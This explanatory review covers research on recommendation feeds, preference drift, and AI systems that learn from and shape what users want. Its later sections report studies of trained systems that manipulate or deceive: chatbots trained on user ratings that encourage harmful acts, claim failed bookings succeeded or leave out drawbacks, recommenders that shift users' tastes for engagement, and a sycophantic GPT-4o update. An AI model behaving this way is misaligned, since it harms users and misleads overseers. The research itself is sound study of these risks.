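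The same experiment shows how behaviour can be a misleading measure of preference. Users reacted to fewer like-minded posts in total, but to a larger share of those they still saw. That share may have risen because the remaining posts were the most appealing ones, so an analyst who knew only the share might wrongly conclude that users' taste for like-minded sources had grown.

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a site that imitated YouTube to examine exposure, behaviour and opinion. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Some participants saw balanced recommendations, with two on each side of the issue, while others saw slanted ones, with three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't. The average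 viewing time was 23 minutes.

Participants who already had a clear position chose more videos on their own side when recommendations were slanted that way than when they were balanced. The share was 6 percentage points higher for liberals and 12 points higher for conservatives. Clicking at random would also have produced a rise of about 12 points, so the greater supply of agreeable videos could explain the change in behaviour without any change in taste.

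Opinions barely moved. The slant had a significant effect in only two comparisons, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, it made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04 points, depending on the study.

These results are weaker evidence about real feeds than they might seem. Participants chose at most four videos, so a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points changed, on average, a quarter to a half of one video. Watching half a video more from one's own side is unlikely to radicalise anyone. When the researchers varied the first video instead, which changed what everyone saw, they found clearer effects on moderates who then received slanted recommendations.

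A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. The researchers also found that YouTube's real recommendations on these subjects did not become more extreme.

The slant had a larger effect on viewing time in some groups. In one experiment, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. A platform that tracks viewing time could therefore see a strong response to its recommendations even if its users' opinions stayed the same.

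### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments took an algorithm away from people who were already using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied the effect of giving an algorithm to people who weren't using one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had used the chronological one.

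Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who stayed as they were. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. Positive numbers in the table mean a shift in a conservative direction, in SD:

| Attitude | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
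|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |

Only the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. People who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarization. The effects on attitudes seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

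If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, the combined figure in the right-hand column would be about −0.12. Its rough 95% confidence interval is −0.03 to 0.06, so the data rule out a reversal of more than about a quarter of the effect.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help to explain this asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and it favoured conservative content. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, while people who switched it off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. The researchers also checked what a chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment for users who let them record their feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage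 points higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not, so going back to a chronological feed wouldn't remove this material.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People may have followed conservative accounts because their opinions had already changed. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence that its effects persist comes from comparing two different kinds of user. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

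The experiment doesn't provide a drift rate either, because the researchers measured these attitudes only once, at the end. To test whether the effect outlasts the algorithm, they could turn the algorithm on for some users with chronological feeds, turn it off after a few weeks, and keep measuring those users' opinions.

### Hostile posts and "years" of polarization

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that targeted only one kind of content on X. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features were targeted, and they made up about 11% of the average participant's feed. A browser extension reordered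 the feed as it loaded.

The study followed 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days each in the summer of 2024. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

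Seeing fewer hostile posts raised these ratings by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). The effects were similar in size even though exposure fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by only 23% in the other. But the intervals are so wide that the true effect in one experiment could be several times as large as in the other.

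Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger of about 5 points out of 100, in the expected directions. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, which suggests the changes didn't last. But that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion on social media in the past week, while the in-feed surveys asked how they felt at that moment, so the results aren't fully comparable.

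Piccardi and colleagues describe their effects as equivalent to about 3 and 3.6 years of change in American affective polarization. Such comparisons use a simple division:

equivalent years = effect in degrees / average yearly change in the population

The published figures imply a yearly change of about 0.7 degrees. At that rate, the confidence interval for the "three years" runs from about two and a half months to nearly six years.

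The number of years also depends on which trend researchers choose. Piccardi and colleagues cite Santoro and Broockman (2022), *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, as a precedent. In that experiment, people talked with a supporter of the other party about their idea of a perfect day, and their warmth towards the other party's voters rose by 9 degrees. Santoro and Broockman equated this with more than two decades of polarization, which implies a yearly change of less than 0.45 degrees. At that rate, the 2.11 degrees on X would equal about 4.7 years or more, instead of three.

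We also can't tell from a comparison in years how long an effect will last. The effect of the perfect-day conversations supposedly matched two decades of national change, but it had disappeared three months later. Piccardi and colleagues didn't follow participants beyond the day after the experiment. The comparison helps us judge whether 2 degrees is a lot, but it doesn't mean that a week of reordered posts can undo three years of national change.

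### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments can't explain much of the disagreement. The longest ones, on Facebook and Instagram, found no effect on attitudes, while one week of reordered posts on X had a measurable effect.

The amount of political content is a more likely explanation. Political posts made up a median of 6.9% of what all active American Facebook users saw, and news made up 6.7%. On X, about half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' sample were political. Nyhan and colleagues also mostly replaced like-minded posts with posts from neutral sources, not opposing ones, so users didn't see many more arguments against their views.

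Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings towards the other party are harder to shift in a few weeks than opinions on current events. Most people had probably disliked the other party for years when the X experiment began, but they were still learning about the investigations of Trump. But the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that a feed can affect feelings towards the other party if researchers alter the posts most likely to provoke them.

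When people are surveyed also matters. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter (now X) users how they felt about the other political side after reading each post. They reported more negative feelings after posts chosen by the algorithm than after posts from a chronological feed. Answers given right after a post may capture a passing reaction that a survey weeks later would miss.

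The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on Facebook, but the separate effects on X were between 0.08 and 0.12 SD. The Facebook study could therefore have missed an effect only slightly smaller than the one on X.

If much of an algorithm's influence comes through the accounts people follow, taking people off a platform should affect them more than changing how it sorts their posts. Some evidence supports this. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment around the 2020 election, leaving Facebook lowered net support for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance.

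None of these experiments can measure how an algorithm changes what people write. If a platform gives hostile posts more attention, politicians and activists may write more of them. The control group, users with chronological feeds, then sees those posts too, so the comparison misses that part of the algorithm's effect. Measuring it would probably require changing the algorithm for whole communities whose members mostly read one another's posts, and comparing them with similar communities that kept the old algorithm.

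## What happens when a learning system underestimates how fast people change?

A learning system that underestimates how fast people change gives too much weight to old information, so its estimate of what a person wants falls behind. In a simple model, assuming one tenth of the true drift rate leads to about seven times the squared error of assuming the correct rate. In a related problem, AI assistants often keep acting on a preference after the user has mentioned something that should change it. Both problems occur even when the system has no influence on the person.

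### How much of the past should a system use?

Suppose a music app asks someone to rate jazz every day and estimates how much they like it now by averaging the last *w* ratings. Each rating includes random noise with standard deviation σ, and the person's true liking moves by δ per day in one direction. Researchers call a quantity like the person's true liking non-stationary because it changes while the system is learning it.

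A longer window cancels more noise, which contributes σ²/w to the squared error. But the ratings in the window are about w/2 days old on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about δw/2. Together:

squared error = δ²w²/4 + σ²/w

The lag term grows with w while the noise term shrinks. The total is smallest when one more day would add as much lag error as it removes noise, which happens at δ²w/2 = σ²/w². Solving for w gives:

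best window = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and a true drift of 0.01 per day, the designer's assumption has these effects:

| Assumed drift per day | Window (days) | Squared error the designer expects | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 (correct) | 27 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.001 | 126 | 0.012 | 0.40 |

Underestimating drift tenfold increases the error more than overestimating it tenfold, which only triples the error. Underestimating by that much also makes the designer overconfident, since the actual error is 34 times the expected one. A designer who assumes no drift would average every rating ever given. After 1,000 days, that average would lag by 5 points, and today's rating alone would be a much better estimate.

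The formula assumes the person keeps moving in the same direction. If each day's change is equally likely to be up or down, many changes cancel out, and the best window in this example grows to about 173 days. Old ratings are also more useful if people tend to return to their usual opinions, as respondents in the General Social Survey panels did.

### Sudden changes

People can also change abruptly, for example after a diagnosis or a new job. A sliding window of 27 ratings still contains some old ones until the person has given 27 new ones. Discounting forgets more smoothly. It gives the newest rating a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. Under steady drift, discounting does as well as a window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) ratings, so γ = 0.929 matches the 27-day window and γ = 0.984 matches the 126-day one. After a sudden jump, the methods recover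 differently. The table shows how much of the jump is still missing from the estimate:

| New ratings since the jump | 27-day window | γ = 0.929 | 126-day window | γ = 0.984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 48% | 92% | 85% |
| 27 | 0% | 14% | 79% | 65% |
| 126 | 0% | under 1% | 0% | 14% |

A system can also try to detect the jump and discard everything before it. It could compare the average of the last 20 ratings with the average of the 50 before them, and restart if they differ by more than three times the SD that noise alone would give that difference. With σ = 1, that threshold is 0.79. If the person's liking had jumped by 1 point 20 days ago, this test would detect it about 78% of the time. Steady drift of 0.01 per day, or 1 point every 100 days, is harder to detect because it creates an average gap of only 0.35. The test would have about a 5% chance of detecting it on any given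 day. Change detection therefore works better alongside a window or discount than as a replacement for one.

### Limits that no algorithm can beat

*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) examines how much drift a learner can tolerate. In its example, Rip van Winkle repeatedly wakes briefly, guesses whether some action suits the current state of the world, hears the right answer and goes back to sleep. The rule that determines the right answer changes slightly during each nap.

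In their model, the drift rate is the chance that the right answer to a random question changes between one nap and the next. The learner wants to be wrong no more than a share ε of the time. The complexity of the possible rules, d, is the largest number of questions for which those rules can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. Helmbold and Long prove that, for two common families of rules, no algorithm can succeed if the drift rate exceeds a constant times:

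ε² / d

Halving the error rate requires drift to be four times slower. A simple method comes close to this limit by keeping only recent examples and choosing the rule that fits them best.

The proof relies on unavoidable guesses. If a truck is moving slowly along a dusty road and there is no way to know whether it is spraying water, the first answer to whether a spot behind it is wet is a guess with even odds of being right. Each additional road with its own truck adds another such guess.

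This drift rate is measured per example, not per day. An assistant that gets information about a user's diet once a month faces about 30 times as much drift between examples as one that gets it daily. Helmbold and Long's method doesn't require the drift rate in advance, but they point out that aiming for a particular error rate amounts to assuming that drift stays below some limit.

Recommendation systems have a further difficulty, because they mostly learn about the items they show. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, model a system that picks one of K options in each of T rounds and sees only the reward from that option. A variation budget, V, limits how much the options' average rewards can change in total. Regret is the reward the system loses compared with always picking whichever option is best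 at the time. In the worst case, even the best algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to:

K^(1/3) × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The hardest case is when one option is better than the others by so little that another overtakes it before the system can identify it as the best.

If V stays fixed, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the system gains experience. But if people keep changing at the same rate, V and total regret both grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round doesn't shrink towards zero, however long the system runs. The system can still be useful when people change slowly, because its regret per round is then lower. That regret is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, so people would have to change eight times more slowly to halve it.

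Besbes and colleagues come close to the best possible result with an algorithm that forgets everything and restarts at intervals proportional to (T/V)^(2/3). Since V/T is the average drift per round, this matches the scaling in the window formula, where the best window is proportional to δ^(−2/3). *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic restarts, sliding windows and discounting can all achieve the best possible growth rate, so the choice between them seems to matter less than setting the rate of forgetting correctly.

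Tuning a learning system is difficult when the variation budget V is unknown. Zhang (2026) proves in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that even with noise-free rewards, no single policy can match the best policy for every possible budget. Its loss grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds per option. Even with less noise, the system still needs to recheck options that may have improved unseen. A listener may have come to like opera since a music app stopped offering it, and the app can find out only by offering it again or asking.

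### Training language models on old judgements

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. One standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It gives a comparison from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. If preferences changed in between, DPO treats the disagreement between old and new comparisons as random noise.

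Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add discounting to this method and call the result non-stationary DPO. For a judgement made at time t, with the present at time T, the loss is:

loss = −γ^(T−t−1) × log(sigmoid(h))

Training minimises the sum of these losses. The term h measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The sigmoid function turns h into a probability. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

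Suppose preferences reverse after step 80 of 100, with the same number of judgements at every step. Under ordinary DPO, the judgements made after the reversal have 20% of the total weight, so the model mostly learns the old preference. With γ = 0.95, those judgements have about 65%.

Son and colleagues tested the method using only simulated drift on Llama 2, an older open model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gradually blended American survey answers into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 steps. On new questions, a model trained with ordinary DPO picked the currently preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the discounted version and 50% for guessing. Adding the time step to each prompt didn't help much, so the model didn't learn from dates alone that newer judgements mattered more.

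In other experiments, a different automated scorer took over partway through and reversed many of the judgements. Discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the judgements. It did no harm when preferences stayed the same.

These results show that discounting can work, but they probably overstate its value for ordinary changes in public opinion, because American opinion won't shift to match German opinion while a company collects one dataset. Son and colleagues also report that the two methods performed about equally when changing the scorer reversed 70% of judgements or fewer, although on another dataset discounting still helped at 70% if the change was recent.

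A real developer would also have to choose γ without knowing how much preferences had changed. The method's theory assumes a known limit on total drift, and in one set of experiments the researchers used the date of the change to set γ. If total drift is four times as large as the developer assumed, 1 − γ should be twice as large under the theory. A single value of γ also discounts old judgements about grammar as quickly as those about politics, although opinions on grammar probably change more slowly.

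### Following one person's change of mind

Discounted training updates one model for everyone, but a personal assistant has to track each user's changes separately. Ideally, it would also distinguish a considered change of mind from one caused by conversational pressure.

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tested this with 2,400 scripted user histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, covering health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, the user revised a belief after seeing new evidence. In others, the conversation pushed towards a different view without offering any evidence. Seven older models had to estimate the user's beliefs on scales from −1 to 1. Here are the scores of four of them when they could also see five earlier sessions:

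| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift resistance | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Revision accuracy is 1 minus the model's error divided by the size of the real change. If a user moves from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model estimates 0.5, it scores 0.75. Evidence sensitivity is how often the model's estimate moves noticeably in sessions with new evidence, minus how often it does so in sessions with only conversational pressure.

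Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a consistent trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift. The contrast between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this conclusion, but the results across all seven models don't support it well. The two scores have a positive correlation of about 0.5, so models that were better at one tended to be better at the other.

The drift-resistance score is also hard to interpret. The published formula compares the direction of the model's update with the direction of the user's real change. It gives a score of 1 whenever the user's belief stays the same, whatever the model does, and a low score when the belief changes and the model follows it correctly. Evidence sensitivity is a better guide, and on that measure all seven models responded more to evidence than to pressure.

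The users in Myakala and colleagues' study were scripted, so nothing a model wrote could have changed their beliefs. The results therefore don't support the paper's further claim that current models reinforce users' beliefs.

### Outdated memories

Assistants with cross-session memory often fail to notice that a stored preference has become outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models and memory systems tested, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly.

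Its performance depended heavily on how the question was worded. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, it recognised the old information as outdated 92% of the time if asked directly. But if the question took the old information for granted, it corrected the mistake only 30% of the time. Users rarely ask an assistant whether its memory is out of date, so the lower figure is probably closer to everyday use.

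Memory systems can find new information but fail to update the old memories it undermines. LightMem's search for relevant memories returned the new remark for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it. But when the system saved new remarks and recalled the old ones they undermined, it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides which older memories still hold whenever it saves something new. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests that mentioned neither remark, though, the prototype succeeded less than half the time.

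*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversations for each of 360 users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, and the users mentioned these events without stating their new preferences. Models then had to choose the most suitable of five replies, and for most changed preferences, one of the replies matched the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct reply 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. Outdated preferences therefore explain only a small part of the errors, and models had trouble matching replies to any preference, changed or unchanged. The scores are low partly because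 Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

In another test on 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could apply a new preference when told about it but often failed to infer it from an event. Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse, because a conversation about a new job has little in common with a later question about how to prepare for a debate.

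It may be better to label an outdated preference than to delete it. In one *HabitusMem* (2026) case, an assistant must avoid suggestions based on a preference the user has withdrawn. If the record is marked "retracted" rather than deleted, the assistant can recognise the same idea in different words. In one *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) example, a memory that crossed out a simulated user's old food preferences scored 0.18 higher over 20 tasks than one that only searched past records. These are single cases, but labelling also suits how people change, because a broken leg heals and people often return to old tastes.

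### Assumed and measured rates

Li and colleagues based their simulated changes on a study of real people. About every two weeks for 13 weeks, 160 participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a 7-point scale. They also described an event they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the 470 events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points. The researchers gave each simulated event a 15% chance of changing preferences.

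This estimate could be much too high, because it counts raw changes in ratings. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.65 and nobody's preferences change. If the ratings have an SD of 2 points, noise alone would produce this pattern after about 19% of events. With an SD of 1.5, noise would produce it after 3%. Planned events that were cancelled would make a useful comparison.

Even at 17.5%, most events leave preferences largely unchanged. But 59% of the questions in HorizonBench concern a changed preference. Tuning an assistant to this benchmark might therefore make it too quick to assume that a new job or home has changed what the user wants.

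In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 30 days of social media activity. They classified 77% of 1,554 preferences as reinforced over that time and 13% as fading. However, each simulated user combines the activity of about ten real people with similar interests, so these figures don't show how often an individual's tastes change.

For slower changes, the window formula roughly estimates how long information stays useful. Suppose someone rates their support for a policy every week on a scale from 0 to 100, with an error variance of 219, as in the earlier reliability example. The best window is about 51 weeks if their opinion moves steadily by 3 points a year, roughly the pace measured for basic values, and about 8 weeks if it moves by 1 point a week.

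Learning systems seem to need a shorter memory for musical taste than for values. In the Spotify data, the latest quarter gets 36% of the weight. If the weight on older listening falls at the same rate, half of the total weight goes to roughly the last five months. Son and colleagues used a γ of 0.95 in several experiments, which halves a judgement's weight after about 14 steps. That is about three months if a step is a week, but more than a year if a step is a month.

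No single forgetting rate suits all these cases. An assistant could use different rates for music, politics and diet, but a slow average rate would still miss the few people who change suddenly. When an event makes a change plausible but uncertain, asking the user will probably work better than adjusting the rate.

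## What happens when the system causes the change it is learning from?

A system that shapes people's tastes can end up predicting them perfectly, because the tastes and the predictions settle at values that match. Faster tracking reduces errors when people change for outside reasons, but here it only brings tastes and predictions to the same end point sooner. Training can also reward a system for changing people. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations, but in one real case, training on users' ratings probably helped make ChatGPT more flattering.

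### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a music app measures a listener's taste for jazz as the share of their listening, from 0 to 1, that they would like to be jazz. Hearing more jazz raises that share:

taste next period = x₀ + k × content shown

content shown = g × current taste

Here x₀ is the listener's taste if the app plays no jazz, and k is how strongly the content affects taste. An app with a g of 1.2 plays 20% more jazz than the listener currently wants.

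If x₀ is 0.2 and k is 0.5, taste rises from 0.2 to 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44 over the first three periods. It settles at the level that reproduces itself:

settled taste = x₀ / (1 − k × g) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The app now predicts the listener's taste perfectly and its records show no drift, but it has more than doubled their taste for jazz.

If the app instead moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards the listener's latest taste each period, taste takes 33 periods to pass 0.45, compared with 4 before. It still settles at 0.5.

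Once a listener's taste has settled, the records can't show whether the app influenced it. A listener who had always wanted 50% jazz, whatever the app played, would produce the same data. Telling the two cases apart requires changing how much jazz the app plays and checking whether the listener's taste changes too.

If k × g is greater than 1, as it is when g is 2.2, the equations make taste grow without limit. In practice, the app would be playing only jazz by the third period, and taste would stop at 0.7 only because the app couldn't add any more jazz.

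### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition under which such a loop settles. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a developer trains a model, puts it into use, collects the data that people produce in response, and trains again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if:

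ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the population. It limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the function that scores the model's errors. When γ is large, one model is clearly the best for any given data.
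- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. In the jazz example with squared errors, γ and β are both 2 and ε is k × g, so the condition is again that k × g is below 1.

When people react too strongly to a model's predictions, repeated retraining can fail to settle on a stable model. For example, if all drivers avoid a road when the model forecasts heavy traffic and return when it forecasts light traffic, each retrained model will make the opposite forecast from the last.

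*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that the same threshold applies when developers adjust a model in small steps instead of fully retraining it. But neural network losses generally lack the required curvature, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without that curvature by changing the assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

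A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, even at prediction. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, because forecasting 75% makes the true chance 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though the true chance is then only 77%. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

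Neither forecast accounts for what anyone wants. In the jazz example, a taste of 0.5 is stable whether the listener is happy with it or would have preferred to stay at 0.2.

### When changing people pays

A training objective creates an influence incentive when it rewards a system for changing a person instead of serving them. For example, a recommender trained to predict clicks can improve its score by making users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that such an incentive can exist without affecting what an algorithm learns. An algorithm that optimises only the next click gets no credit for making later clicks easier to predict.

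A change in the training method can reveal a system's incentive to make its future data easier to predict. In one test, an algorithm had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. However, guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. Algorithms trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often came to guess above 0.5, because those that did had easier numbers to predict later.

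The researchers also simulated a news recommender in which showing users a topic always increased their interest in it. Adding the same kind of selection among 20 learners made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the best-rated one is selecting in a similar way, so it might favour a version that changes its users, even if nobody trained any version to plan ahead.

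### Which self should the system serve?

Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an AI takes a series of actions that change its situation, and a fixed reward function scores the results. In the dynamic version, the AI's actions can also change the person, and therefore the reward function.

In one example, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them makes him believe them, and he then rates the same content at +100. For an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and more than 0 from the third onwards.

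No way of treating Bob is best by both his old and his new standards, so the designer has to decide which should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being changed |
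| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with natural drift left unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step at a time | Less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
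| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as "correct" | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each with a veto | May allow only inaction |

Feeds trained to maximise long-term engagement resemble the first row. The usual way of training chatbots on human judgements is closer to the second row, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

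Serving a person's initial wishes can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

ParetoUD lets the AI act only if every version of the person considers the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. For Bob, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

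Carroll and colleagues conclude that perhaps no objective avoids both harmful influence and excessive caution. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail in practice. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### Tests on simulated users

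Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations show how much a recommender with a long-term objective can change its users. The simulations represented tastes as points on a circle and made users' choices less random at some points than at others. Users were more engaged where their choices were less random, so the recommender could increase long-term engagement by moving them there.

The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for natural drift. They added the last two scores to the recommender's training objective to penalise it for moving users away from those two sets of tastes.

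| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but the items users chose had about zero value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The penalised recommender's high total is less impressive than it looks, because it was trained to maximise that same total.

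A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated clicks and predict how they would change. The model ranked the recommenders correctly. But when the researchers used it to train a long-term recommender without a penalty, it overestimated that recommender's total as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised version was almost exactly right. A platform relying on such a model might therefore underestimate the harm done by its most manipulative recommender.

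These results show that the incentive can have a large effect, but the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the system, so real feeds may not behave this way.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

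The therapy chatbot learned this behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It picked out those users from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference from the original model.

These models mostly learned which users to please rather than how to change their preferences. In one exception, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. Those who did then enjoyed it and rated later replies higher, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

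### The GPT-4o update

A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

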